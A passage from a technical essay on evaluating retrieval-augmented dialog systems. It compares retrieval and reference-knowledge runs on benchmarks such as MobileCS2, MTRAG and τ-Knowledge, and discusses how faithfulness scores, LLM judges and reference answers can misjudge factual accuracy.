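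It's better to estimate $a$ and $b$ on the same turns, changing only what the generator receives. If a developer instead estimates them from one ordinary run, by sorting the turns according to whether the retriever succeeded, $a$ comes from the easier turns and $b$ from the harder ones, so the gap between them partly reflects difficulty.

### Four runs on the same turns

| Run | What the generator receives besides the conversation |
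|---|---|
| No retrieval | Nothing |
| Real retrieval | The retriever's top pieces |
| Reference knowledge | The pieces that annotators marked |
| Reference knowledge plus distractors | The marked pieces, plus enough other retrieved pieces to make up the usual number |

All four runs should use the same generator, instructions and scoring. Suppose they score 0.10, 0.52, 0.80 and 0.74, in the order of the table.

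Going from no retrieval to real retrieval adds 0.42, which is the net value of the retriever. Reference knowledge adds another 0.28, roughly the most that a perfect retriever could add with this generator. The run with distractors splits that 0.28. The score drops by 0.06 when irrelevant pieces surround the right ones, and by another 0.22 when the right ones may be missing. So a filter that removes irrelevant pieces would probably help much less than a retriever that finds more of the relevant ones.

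The retriever can't have caused the last 0.20, between the reference-knowledge run and a perfect score. The generator didn't necessarily cause it either, since annotators may have marked the wrong piece or a good reply may have been scored too low. Someone has to read a sample of these failures to find out.

The net value of retrieval can hide large gains and losses. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, first asked models questions without any passages and split the questions into those each model got right and those it got wrong. The net effect of retrieval is then

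$$\Delta = p_{\text{wrong}}\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}} + p_{\text{right}}\,\Delta_{\text{right}},$$

where each $p$ is a share of the questions and each $\Delta$ on the right is the change in accuracy within that group. A model with seven billion parameters got 81.5% of the questions wrong on its own. With real retrieval it answered 8.0% of those correctly, but lost 51.2% of the answers it had previously got right. The net effect was $0.815 \times 8.0 - 0.185 \times 51.2 = -3.0$ points.

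With reference passages, the same model gained 14.6% of the first group but still lost 41.6% of the second, a net gain of 4.2 points. Telling a smaller model that it could ignore unhelpful passages hardly changed its score.

These figures probably underrate the generators. Pandey's reference passage was any passage in the collection that contained the answer string. A passage can mention "1969" without saying what happened that year, and one passage often can't support an answer that combines several facts. The scoring also required an exact match, so a correct but wordy answer failed. The models were small, and most were compressed to fit a modest graphics card. The split is still well worth copying because it takes only one extra run and shows whether retrieval is doing harm that doesn't show up in the average.

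### Reference knowledge in customer-service dialogs

Cai and colleagues ran most of these tests on MobileCS2 in 2025, always with GPT-2 as the generator:

| Knowledge in training | Knowledge in testing | BLEU | BERTScore | Inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 17.3 | 0.652 | 0.011 |
| Retrieved | Retrieved | 22.2 | 0.668 | 0.145 |
| Retrieved | Reference | 48.0 | 0.720 | 0.392 |
| Reference | Retrieved | 14.1 | 0.640 | 0.127 |

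The second and third rows use the same trained generator. Replacing the retriever's output with reference knowledge raised Inform from 0.145 to 0.392 and more than doubled BLEU. The challenge's combined score for replies rose 68%, from 0.590 to 0.992. A response score measured with real retrieval therefore depends heavily on the retriever, even when a table lists it as the generator's score.

These numbers also allow a rough check of the formula. If $a = 0.392$ and $b = 0.011$, then an Inform rate of 0.145 requires $r$ to be about 0.35. That is between the retriever's recall for product entries and its recall for FAQ entries, whether counting the top piece or the top five. Poor retrieval could therefore plausibly explain most of the gap between 0.145 and 0.392.

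But the replies lacked most of the requested information when the annotated pieces were supplied. Even with a perfect retriever, this system's Inform rate would have been about 0.39. A current model would presumably use the pieces better, though some of the failures may come from the annotations or the scoring rule.

The reference-knowledge run may also overstate the generator's quality. The MobileCS2 annotators worked backward from the agent's reply, so the knowledge they marked can contain some of the agent's own words. A generator that copies those words will produce a response closer to the reference than if it had received the same fact in the company's original wording. This would help explain why BLEU rose so much.

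The leak can involve the choice of facts as well as the wording. Suppose a customer asks about a plan, and the company's record lists the price, the allowance, the start date and six conditions. The agent mentions the price and one condition. If the annotator wrote down only those two facts, the generator no longer has to decide which facts matter. In a real system, a perfect retriever would return the whole record and leave that decision to the generator. To test for both leaks, evaluators can replace the marked pieces with the original records for a sample of turns and measure how far the scores drop.

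In the last row of the table, a generator trained on reference knowledge did worse with real retrieval than one trained on retrieved pieces. Its BLEU score of 14.1 was even lower than that of the model with no knowledge base. Cai and colleagues explain that a generator has to learn to tell whether a retrieved piece is right, and it gets no practice if every piece in training is correct.

The difference in Inform, 0.127 against 0.145, is much weaker evidence than the fall in BLEU. If Inform covers about 890 turns, the difference is about 16 turns, which could easily be chance. The organisers' 2024 baseline was also trained on reference knowledge, so its training, as well as the retriever, may have contributed to its poor performance.

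### Adding distractors

Cai and colleagues didn't test reference knowledge together with distractors, but Katsis and colleagues did for MTRAG. In their middle setting, the generator received the reference passages along with enough of Elser's top results to make five in total. They used the 426 turns that had at most two reference passages, so that everything needed would fit. Here are the scores of four models on RB_llm, the LLM judge's comparison with the reference response:

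| Model | Reference | Reference plus distractors | Real retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

GPT-4o and Llama 405B both lost 0.07 in total, but apparently for different reasons. GPT-4o lost 0.05 to distractors and 0.02 to missing passages, while Llama lost 0.02 to distractors and 0.05 to missing passages. These differences are small, and on the word-based measure, RB_alg, both models lost more to distractors. The split is therefore too uncertain to guide a purchase or a redesign based on the idea that GPT-4o needs cleaner results and Llama needs more complete ones.

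The selected turns exclude every question with three or more reference passages, which removes many cases where a retriever is likely to miss something. Missing passages therefore probably harm responses more across the whole benchmark than in the selected turns.

The smallest and 70B Llama models did slightly better with distractors than without them. With only the reference passages, both output "I don't know" too often, and extra passages led them to answer more. So the reference-knowledge run isn't always an upper limit. It can also reveal which questions are unanswerable, as the empty passage lists did in the SemEval competition. About 55 of the 426 turns were presumably unanswerable, so some of the drop in scores attributed to distractors may come from losing that hint.

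All the models scored well below the reference response, which got 0.94 from the same judge. Even with perfect passages, GPT-4o scored 0.21 below the reference, three times what it lost when it used real retrieval instead. Differences in wording may explain part of that 0.21, but better retrieval could close only a small part of GPT-4o's total gap with real retrieval.

Rosenthal and colleagues repeated the reference and real-retrieval runs on MTRAG-UN with 13 mostly newer models. The average RB_llm score fell from 0.62 in the reference run to 0.57 in the real-retrieval run. GPT-OSS-120B, the best model in both runs, fell the most, from 0.76 to 0.65, while the weakest model stayed at 0.50.

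The best and worst models were 0.26 apart with reference passages but only 0.15 apart with real retrieval. The formula predicts a narrowing like this. If two generators differ only in $a$, their overall scores differ by $r(a_1 - a_2)$, so a poor retriever shrinks a good generator's measured advantage. A company that tests new generators with a weak retriever could easily conclude that none of them is worth paying for.

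However, the limit on the number of passages also contributed to the fall of 0.05. The reference run supplied up to ten passages and the real run only five, so even a perfect retriever could not have matched the reference run on a question with eight relevant passages.

### Agents that search for themselves

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as customer-service agents for a simulated bank, with a language model playing the customer. The agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents and act on them, for instance by ordering a replacement card. The 97 tasks require an average of 18.6 documents each. The agent passes a task only if the bank's database ends up in the correct state, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's wording, as similarity scores do.

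| Run | Tasks passed on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| No knowledge base | About 2% on average |
| Agent searches for itself | 17% to 19% on average, 25.5% at best |
| Required documents supplied | 32% on average, 39.7% at best |
| Entire knowledge base in the prompt | About 12% at best |

The 2% comes from two tasks that check whether agents avoid inventing information, so memory was practically useless here. Supplying the required documents nearly doubled the average pass rate, but the best agent still failed 60% of the tasks.

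One task shows why documents alone aren't enough. A customer wants to dispute a payment and also asks for a higher credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is open, so the agent has to settle the dispute first. Many agents just handled the requests in the order the customer made them. Answering a factual question rarely requires planning like this, so the 60% doesn't measure how often ordinary question answering fails.

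The last row is an extreme version of the test with distractors. The prompt contained every required document, so recall was perfect, but it also contained hundreds of irrelevant ones. GPT-5.2 passed 32.7% of the tasks with only the required documents, 23% to 26% when it searched for itself, and about 12% with the entire knowledge base. It did better with incomplete search results than with everything at once. However, the prompt was about 195,000 tokens long, so this run tests how well the model handles very long texts as well as how well it resists distractors.

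When an agent writes its own searches, the gap in pass rates between supplied and retrieved documents can't be due to the retriever alone. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.7% of the tasks with the documents supplied but 18.3% with one of the search tools, a loss of 21 points. GPT-5.2 lost nine points with the same tool, falling from 32.7% to 23.5%, and overtook Claude. The tool found 57% of the required documents when Claude wrote the searches, and 28% when GPT-5.2 wrote them with its reasoning mode turned off. So $r$ in the formula depends on both the agent and the search tool.

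The best model of March 2026 scored 39.7% when it was given the documents. Qwen3.8 Max now leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard for the same tasks, with 51.3%. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, an update from the company that built the benchmark, reports 37.4% for GPT-5.5 with its own searches. The set-ups may differ somewhat, but 39.7% was clearly a limit of the earlier models rather than of the tasks.

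A reference-knowledge result is therefore no longer valid once the generator changes. Repeating the test needn't take much work, because EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, has ready-made settings for running the banking test with no documents, keyword search, the required documents or the entire knowledge base.

### Separating out the conversation

In a dialog, both parts can also fail because of how the user's need comes out over several messages. Handa and Azad tested this by asking the same 750 questions in three ways:

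- the whole question in one message;
- a list of clues in one message;
- one clue per turn.

One question asks when a particular *Real Housewives* series began. The series is from the largest city of the state where the radio station WEKL transmits. In the multi-turn version, the user first asks when a certain series started, then says it is a *Real Housewives* series, then that it is from the largest city of a state, and finally that WEKL transmits in that state. Ten language models answered questions in 1.5 million simulated conversations, with seven different retrievers and with no retrieval.

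Answer quality was 11.7% lower over several turns than with the whole question, when each search used all the user's messages so far. When each search used only the latest message, the drop was 16.3%. The list of clues makes it possible to split the drop in two. Going from the whole question to the list changes the wording but keeps everything in one message. Going from the list to separate turns keeps the clues the same but spreads them out. These are the changes in F1 when searches used all the messages:

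| Retriever | Whole question | Change with a list of clues | Further change over several turns | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches keywords) | 36.5 | −11.7 | +5.2 | −6.5 |
| Dense (compares vectors) | 45.4 | −7.2 | +1.2 | −6.0 |
| HippoRAG (looks up names in a graph) | 45.6 | −1.4 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| No retrieval | 23.0 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −4.0 |

Handa and Azad call a loss from the new wording "lost in translation". The loss was largest for BM25, whose recall@5 fell from 45.6% to 18.6% with the list of clues, although the list had the same content as the original question. HippoRAG first has a language model pick out the names in a question, so the phrasing around them matters much less. BM25 recovered some of the loss over several turns, probably because each turn gave it another chance to find the evidence.

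The other kind of loss, "lost in conversation", occurs when the retriever finds the evidence but the generator fails to put it together across turns. In the last row of the table, which serves as a control, language models lost four points over several turns with no retriever. A decline in scores later in a conversation therefore isn't necessarily caused by retrieval.

Handa and Azad found that latest-message searches retrieved 61.0% of the evidence over the whole conversation, compared with 56.7% for the whole question. Yet the answers were 7.1 points worse. They conclude that the model must also combine the evidence once it is found.

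That is probably right, but the comparison overstates it because the 61.0% counts every passage found at any turn. According to the study, the generator received the messages so far and the current turn's passages, but not passages from earlier turns. In the last turn, the retrieved passages contained only 43.2% of the evidence. The generator often received less evidence than in the single-question test, and evidence from earlier passages remained available only if one of its replies had mentioned it.

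This happened in the *Real Housewives* conversation. At the second turn, the system retrieved a passage about the Atlanta series and mentioned its starting date, October 7, 2008, but gave the New York date as its answer. At the fourth turn, the search found WEKL but nothing about the series. The model identified the city as Atlanta and gave the right date, most likely from its own earlier reply. If that reply had been shorter and left out the Atlanta date, the model might well have failed, and someone checking the final passages would have blamed the retriever.

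A paired comparison gives better evidence. Handa and Azad selected 54,876 pairs in which a search using all the messages so far had retrieved every supporting passage for both the single question and the conversation. The conversations still scored 11.6 points lower, at 62.1 against 73.7. The loss varied widely by generator, from 4.0 points for Gemma-4-31B to 19.0 for Qwen3-14B. Some of the 11.6 points may again come from passages that were no longer in the prompt at the final answer. Another run that kept every passage in the prompt would show how many.

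If anything, the scoring favored the conversations. Handa and Azad counted the best answer a model gave at any turn, so a model had several attempts in a conversation and only one at the single question. But GPT-4o-mini played the users and held back identifying details in a way that few customers would, so the size of the drop could be quite different on real service calls.

Restating all the clues in a final message and using that message as the search query recovered 92% to 123% of the loss for the three retrievers that first extract names or keywords. It recovered only 7% to 39% for the other four, since the restatement was still an awkward query for them.

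A phone company can diagnose a failed turn the same way. Someone rewrites the customer's full request as a single clear question and runs the system again. If the reply is now good, the knowledge base, retriever and generator are probably adequate for clear questions, and the difficulty was in following the conversation. Giving the clear question only to the retriever, and then only to the generator, would show which of them had trouble following the dialog.

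One rerun isn't enough, though, because a reply that improves on the second attempt may just have been lucky. Handa and Azad ran each conversation five times and found that the spread between good and bad runs grew from 13.4 points for single questions to 19.7 for conversations, while the good runs hardly got worse. A developer should repeat both versions several times before blaming any part of the system.

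### Blaming one part for a single reply

Averages over several runs show where a system loses quality, but developers also want to label each bad reply so that the right team can fix it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a rule that needs no reruns:

1. If the retrieved pieces lacked the needed information, blame retrieval.
2. If they contained it but don't support the reply, blame generation.
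3. If they contained it and do support the reply, ask a person to check the reference response and the judge.

The rule picked the right cause for 91% of 600 simulated wrong answers. This is a good result, but the causes were planted, and real failures rarely have such clear causes.

The rule also misses a common fault, where the generator's reply is correct but uninformative. If the generator has the Bilibili record but replies only that the plan includes a monthly data allowance, the record supports the reply, so the rule treats the reference response or the judge as suspect instead of the generator. Checking for informativeness before the third step would catch this.

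*RAGExplorer* (2026), a tool for comparing systems, checks for retrieval failures first and attributes the remaining failures to the generator. Retrieval passes if it finds at least 70% of the required evidence, because systems can often answer correctly from part of it. But if a reply needs four facts, a retriever that finds three passes, even though the missing fact may be the price the customer asked about. The tool could then wrongly attribute the bad response to the generator.

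Checking retrieval first creates another bias, because a turn where both parts would have failed is counted only as a retrieval failure. After a team fixes the retriever, many of these turns will still fail because of the generator. The share of failures attributed to the generator will then rise, even though the generator hasn't changed.

Replacing one part at a time avoids some of these problems. Suppose a system gives 100 bad replies. Replacing the retrieved knowledge with reference knowledge fixes 50 of them, and using a stronger generator fixes 30. If 20 replies are in both groups, then 30 need better retrieval, 10 need a better generator, and 20 could be fixed either way. The remaining 40 may need both changes, or may have a faulty reference response. Blaming the retriever for 50% of the failures and the generator for 30% would count 20 replies twice and leave 40 unexplained.

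Finding the cause of a bad response is even harder when an agent runs several searches, because an early mistake changes everything after it. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted a fault in one search, let the system continue, and tested whether different methods could find the fault. A method based on missing evidence was right 91% of the time when the fault was in the first search, and never when it was in the second or third. It named the first search as the cause in 96% of all failures, so its 91% accuracy there is weak evidence that it can locate faults.

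In a larger test with corrupted content in the second search, an LLM judge identified the right search 49% of the time. The best method based on repairing searches reached 59%, but the test had only 51 cases, so the difference could be due to chance. Developers should therefore check a diagnosis by repairing the suspected search, rerunning the rest of the conversation, and seeing whether the reply improves.

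## What the two scores show about factual accuracy and how to check it directly

A system can retrieve the right knowledge, reply much as a good human agent would, and still tell customers false things. High recall shows that the generator had the knowledge annotators considered necessary, and high response scores show that the replies resembled the reference responses or contained the requested facts. An evaluator computes both scores by comparing the system's output with material annotators prepared, without having to check the customer's actual plan.

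High averages on both scores don't show whether retrieval and response succeeded on the same turns. If the retriever succeeds on 80 of 100 turns and 80 replies are good, both could have succeeded on anywhere between 60 and 80 turns. If it was 60, the other 20 good replies came from turns where the retriever failed. An evaluator who has both scores for each turn should count the turns where both succeeded.

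### Eight ways a reply can turn out

Wu and colleagues note that an answer can be faithful to an incorrect context. Retrieval, faithfulness and truth can in fact combine in every possible way. In these examples, the customer has the Bilibili card, and annotators marked its record as the reference knowledge:

| Reference knowledge retrieved | Reply faithful | Reply true | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
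| Yes | Yes | Yes | The generator copies "15 GB" from an up-to-date record. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The allowance fell to 10 GB last week, but the record and the reply still give 15 GB. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The reply gives the right allowance and adds that the card renews automatically, which is true but appears in no retrieved piece. |
| Yes | No | No | The record gives 15 GB, but the reply promises 30 GB. |
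| No | Yes | Yes | The retriever misses the record but finds an unmarked FAQ entry that excludes Hong Kong, and the reply repeats this correctly. |
| No | Yes | No | The retriever returns a different plan, and the reply repeats its 30 GB. |
| No | No | Yes | The retriever returns branch opening hours, and the generator gives the right 15 GB from memory. |
| No | No | No | The retriever returns branch opening hours, and the generator invents 50 GB. |

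Every combination of the first two columns appears once with a true reply and once with a false one. Recall and faithfulness therefore can't settle whether a given reply is true, though they can make it more likely. Let $f$ be the share of claims that the retrieved pieces support, $q$ the share of those supported claims that are true, and $m$ the share of unsupported claims that are true. Then

$$\text{share of true claims} = fq + (1-f)m.$$

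With $f = 0.9$, $q = 0.95$ and $m = 0.5$, about 90% of the claims are true. If a batch of outdated records lowers $q$ to 0.7, that share falls to 68%, but faithfulness stays at 0.9.

Ru and colleagues published enough detail to estimate these shares for real systems. Their most faithful one combined Llama 3 70B with a retriever that compares vectors. Its claims divide up like this:

| | Reference answer supports the claim | Reference answer doesn't support it |
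|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text supports the claim | 59.8% | 36.0% |
| Retrieved text doesn't support it | 0.8% | 3.3% |

The retrieved text supported 96% of the claims, but the reference answer supported only 61%. More than nine in ten of the claims that the reference answer didn't support had support in the retrieved text, so a faithfulness check would have passed them. Not all of these claims were false, because Ru and colleagues count any claim the reference answer doesn't support as incorrect, even if it is a true and useful addition.

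Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, tested six systems on 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They scored each answer separately for whether it was correct and whether the retrieved passages supported it, which they call groundedness. These are the results for one generator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with two different retrievers:

| Retriever | Marked passage retrieved | Answer grounded | Answer correct |
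|---|---|---|---|
| Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 96% | 77% |
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 95% | 95% |

With the weaker retriever, 96 answers were grounded and 23 were incorrect, so at least 19 were grounded but incorrect. With the better retriever, correctness rose by 18 points and groundedness fell by one, so a developer who tracked only groundedness would have seen no reason to prefer the better retriever.

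Butler and Butler work for Isaacus, which makes the Kanon retriever, so Kanon's lead over its competitors needs independent confirmation. Their affiliation matters less for the gap between groundedness and correctness. An answer counted as correct only if it also contained everything in the reference answer, so some of the 19 were probably incomplete rather than false.

They classify any ungrounded answer as a hallucination, even a correct one, because a lawyer can't verify it from the sources. A phone company might adopt the same rule, since its staff need to trace what the system told a customer. The company should still record whether each answer was true, because a false statement about a bill needs to be corrected.

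### What the Inform rate shows about accuracy

In 2025, Cai and colleagues concluded from Inform rates that fine-tuning a model on customer-service dialogs with retrieved knowledge particularly improved its factual accuracy. The fine-tuned model scored 0.145, while GPT-3.5 with the same retriever scored 0.063 without example dialogs and 0.059 with five.

This is good evidence that the fine-tuned model gave customers the facts they asked for more than twice as often. It is also some evidence about accuracy, because a reply presumably gets no credit for a price that differs from the annotated one. But the Inform rate is little help in judging the accuracy of replies on the roughly 85% of turns where even the fine-tuned model failed. Those replies could have been false, vague but true, or statements that it didn't have the answer.

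Suppose one system gives the requested fact in 15 of 100 turns and a false one in 60. Another gives the requested fact in 6 turns, states something false in 10, and declines to answer in the other 84. The first system has the higher Inform score, 0.15 to 0.06, although it misleads customers six times as often. Nothing in the published results suggests that the fine-tuned model behaved like this, but readers can't rule it out from the Inform score.

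Replies that get full credit can also contain errors, such as the invented free calls. A reply may also get a condition wrong, such as by telling the customer that the 15 GB works in Hong Kong. If the annotators marked only the allowance as requested, the reply loses no credit for this mistake.

Inform probably covers only the turns that need knowledge. If so, it also misses false statements in the other 74% of turns, such as wrong instructions for logging in to Bilibili. To support the conclusion about factual accuracy, someone would have to count the false statements in a sample of both systems' replies, including some from those turns.

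### Checking a reply claim by claim

Because one reply can mix true and false statements, evaluators often split it up. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, describe a widely used way to measure faithfulness:

1. A language model splits the reply into short statements.
2. It compares each statement with the retrieved pieces and decides whether they support it, with a brief explanation.
3. The evaluator divides the number of supported statements by the total.

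If $S$ is the set of statements and $V$ the set of supported ones, the score is

$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}.$$

A dialog system might reply, "Your card costs 19.9 yuan a month and includes 15 GB. The data works in Hong Kong, and you can cancel at any time for free." The retrieved record gives the same price and allowance but limits use to mainland China. Suppose the price rose to 21.9 yuan last week and cancelling is in fact free.

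| Claim | Retrieved record | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| The card costs 19.9 yuan a month. | Supports it | False |
| The card includes 15 GB. | Supports it | True |
| The data works in Hong Kong. | Contradicts it | False |
| The customer can cancel at any time for free. | Doesn't mention it | True |

Faithfulness and the share of true claims are both $2/4 = 0.5$, but a faithfulness check would pass the outdated price and fail the correct statement about cancelling.

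The calculation also treats the claims about Hong Kong and cancelling alike, because the record supports neither. But the Hong Kong claim contradicts the record, which is plainly a generator error, while the record doesn't mention cancelling, which may mean that an FAQ entry is missing. Labelling each claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned shows developers this difference with almost no extra work.

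The faithfulness score depends on how finely the model splits the reply. If it split the first sentence into four claims, listing separately that the customer has a card and that billing is monthly, faithfulness would rise to $4/6 = 0.67$ with no change to the reply. An evaluator comparing two systems should use the same splitting model and prompt for both, and report the average number of claims.

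In a dialog, each claim also has to include the context needed to understand it. Brehme, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-DIVE*, give an example in which a user asked who directed the music video for Cardi B's "Be Careful" and then asked, "When was it released?" The system replied that "Be Careful" came out on March 29, 2018. That is the song's release date, but the video came out on May 21. A judge who saw only the reply would mark the claim as true, so the step that splits replies into claims should receive the conversation and specify what each claim is about.

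Vague statements score well on any faithfulness measure. At TREC, a series of search evaluations organised by the US standards institute NIST, assessors checked whether cited documents supported each sentence of a long answer. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a sentence with full support, which says that the societal impact of sports is "multi-faceted" and then lists the topics in the user's question. The sentence "Your plan includes a monthly data allowance" would pass just as easily.

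In the TREC scoring, sentences without citations also lower recall but not precision. A citation earns 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. Suppose an answer has three sentences, one with full support, one with partial support and one without a citation. Weighted precision divides the 1.5 points by the two citations, which gives 0.75, while weighted recall divides them by the three sentences, which gives 0.5. A system could keep its precision high by citing only the statements most likely to be supported, but its recall would fall.

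### How often the judges are wrong

Es and colleagues report that their method agreed with people 95% of the time about which of two answers was more faithful, but the test was easy. Guessing would have been right half the time. ChatGPT wrote both answers to each question, one with the relevant Wikipedia text and one without. The questions covered 50 events too recent for ChatGPT to have learned about in training, so its answers without the text were presumably often far off.

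Judging single claims is harder. *FACTUM* (2026), a study of false citations, measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Llama 3.1 70B had an average kappa of 0.68 with human assessors on 100 judgments, and the assessors had 0.71 with each other. The model agreed with the assessors nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but neither figure is close to 1.

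The human labels may be wrong. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for unsupported content in summaries of news articles. The models matched the existing human labels 86% to 89% of the time. Two reviewers then re-examined cases where a model disagreed with the label. When both models had disagreed with the label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 71% of cases on one dataset and 87% on the other.

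That probably overstates how often the original labels were wrong. Two of the paper's authors did the re-checking, and they read the models' explanations before deciding. They also didn't re-examine cases where both models agreed with the label, so any mistake that all three shared went unnoticed. LLM judges can share mistakes too, so agreement among several of them is weak evidence that they are right.

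Even a fairly accurate judge can give a misleading picture of a good system. Let $u$ be the true share of unsupported claims, $s$ the share of those that the judge catches, and $e$ the share of supported claims that it flags by mistake. The judge then flags

$$\text{flagged share} = us + (1-u)e.$$

If 5% of the claims are unsupported and the judge is right 90% of the time on both kinds, it flags $0.045 + 0.095 = 14\%$ of them. About two-thirds of the flags are mistakes. An evaluator who has people label a sample of flagged and unflagged claims can estimate $s$ and $e$ and then correct the total:

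$$u = \frac{\text{flagged share} - e}{s - e} = \frac{0.14 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.05.$$

The correction works for averages but can't identify which individual flags are wrong. Similarly, Upadhyay and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 120B ranked whole systems much as NIST's assessors did, but its scores differed more from theirs on single topics. A company can reasonably use such a judge to compare two versions of its system, but a person should confirm a flag before the company tells a customer that a reply was wrong.

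### True answers with low faithfulness scores

MTRAG shows most clearly that a faithfulness score depends on the retriever. Katsis and colleagues use the Ragas faithfulness judge under the name RL_F, which stands for "reference-less faithfulness" because it needs no reference response. They applied it to the human reference responses as well as to the models' replies, on the 426 turns with at most two reference passages:

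| Reply | Reference passages | Reference passages plus distractors | Real retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference response | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Command-R+ | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

The human responses are the same in all three columns, so their score fell from 0.86 to 0.67 only because the retriever missed some of the passages that supported them. With real retrieval, they scored only 0.01 higher than Command-R+, although raters clearly preferred them to the responses of the two models that were rated. An evaluator who saw only the last column might conclude that Command-R+ answered about as well as a person.

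Rosenthal and colleagues found the same on MTRAG-UN, where the score for the reference responses fell from 0.85 to 0.69. Some of that drop again occurs because only five passages are retrieved, while there can be up to ten reference passages.

The reference responses score below 1 even with the reference passages. Judge errors probably explain part of the gap, but the definition of support also matters. Katsis and colleagues allowed annotators to use facts from earlier turns as well as from the passages, and a judge given only the passages will mark those facts as unsupported. Giving the judge the conversation would fix this, but a false statement by the system at turn two would then count as support for repeating it at turn five. Evaluators can avoid this by accepting what users have said about their own situation and checking the system's earlier claims against the passages.

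Extra passages can also raise a model's faithfulness without improving its replies. When Qwen 2.5 72B received distractors along with the reference passages, its RL_F rose from 0.65 to 0.71, while its agreement with the reference responses fell slightly. Katsis and colleagues explain that the models copied from the additional passages. Longer inputs may also happen to support statements the model would have made anyway. Ru and colleagues similarly found that going from five to 20 retrieved pieces raised faithfulness from 88.1% to 92.2%, but also raised the share of claims that repeated incorrect or irrelevant retrieved content from 34.0% to 35.4%.

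RL_F correlated well with people's ratings of faithfulness, so it measures roughly what it is meant to measure, but its correlation with their overall preference between replies was only 0.01. People may still care whether a reply has support. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B received the same average faithfulness rating, 3.5 out of 4, so differences in faithfulness could explain little of people's preference between them, and a faithful reply can still leave out half of the answer.

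Brehme and colleagues found an even wider gap in an industrial system tested on Wikipedia articles. In conversations, an LLM judge rated 96% of its answers correct but only 61% faithful. On standalone questions about the same kind of text, the figures were 99% and 93%. The system searched with only the user's latest message, so a follow-up such as "When was it built?" often retrieved poor passages. The generator presumably answered from its training or from earlier turns, which works for questions about well-known buildings but would fail for questions about a customer's bill.

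### Errors in the knowledge base and the reference responses

Errors in the test data are especially hard to notice when several scores depend on the same source. In MobileCS2, that source is the human agent's reply. If an agent told a customer that a card cost 29.9 yuan when it cost 19.9, the wrong price would appear in the reference response, the reference knowledge and the knowledge base.

A system that retrieves this entry and repeats its wrong price gets perfect recall and faithfulness, credit for informing the customer, and a high similarity score. A system that gives the true price scores lower on all the response measures. All four good scores come from one agent's mistake, so they are not independent evidence that the price is right. Nobody has reported how often this happens in MobileCS2. To find out, someone would have to compare a sample of the annotated facts with the company's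 official prices and rules on the date of each call.

A company with a working system can audit the knowledge base directly. Staff could check a random sample of records to estimate the overall error rate, then prioritize the most frequently retrieved records, since errors there mislead the most customers. A record that was correct when written may be out of date, so staff should compare each one with the current price list or billing system.

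Reference answers written by language models also need checking. In RAG-DIVE, one model simulates the user and generates questions about a document along with reference answers, and a second model checks its output. In one run of 500 turns, the checker rejected 109 outputs, 49 of which had a faulty reference answer. One such answer was that the document named no bartered goods other than farm produce, although it listed sugar, coffee, medicines and more. Even with the checker, a human tester rated only 92.5% of the reference answers correct.

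Careful human work doesn't remove the problem. Butler and Butler criticise a legal question from Humanity's Last Exam, a test that experts around the world helped write. Two brothers split some land, and one brother's estate later corrected his deed so that it covered Lot B instead of Lot A. The official answer gives him both lots, though the question doesn't state which country's law applies.

A small share of wrong reference answers matters more as systems improve. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimated error rate of 3% for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on which GPT-5 with web search scored 95.1%. As many as three of the roughly five points GPT-5 lost could therefore be errors in the test. When a strong system disagrees with the reference, a person should look up the correct answer before marking the system wrong.

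### Checking claims against an independent source

To measure factual accuracy, someone has to compare the system's claims with a source that the test data didn't come from. For a phone company, the procedure could be:

1. Take a sample of replies from all turns, including those where the system didn't search.
2. Split each reply into claims that make sense on their own.
3. Look up each claim in the billing system or the official price list, as it stood on the date of the reply.
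4. Label the claim true, false or impossible to verify.
5. List the facts that the customer asked for and count the missing ones separately.
6. Record whether the system declined to answer, and whether it could have answered.

If the customer with the four-claim reply had also asked how to activate the card, the reply would have two true claims, two false ones and one omission. A single accuracy figure would not show the omission. Counting it as an error would give it the same weight as a false promise of data in Hong Kong, although only the promise could leave the customer with an unexpected bill.

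Fan and colleagues automated the slow part of fact-checking, which is looking things up, for conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the system under test must cite a source for each factual claim.

For the three subjects other than programming, the judge takes five claims from each reply. It searches the web up to five times per claim and can read whole pages and PDF files. It then checks whether the cited source exists and whether that source supports the claim, and counts the claim as a hallucination if either check fails. In one example, a model cited a real paper on SimpleQA but said the questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

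These are the failure rates for two of the strongest models tested, in percent:

| Model | All four subjects | Research questions: source wrong or missing | Research questions: source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8 | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| The same, with web search | 38.2 | 6.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| The same, with web search | 30.2 | 7.0 | 29.5 |

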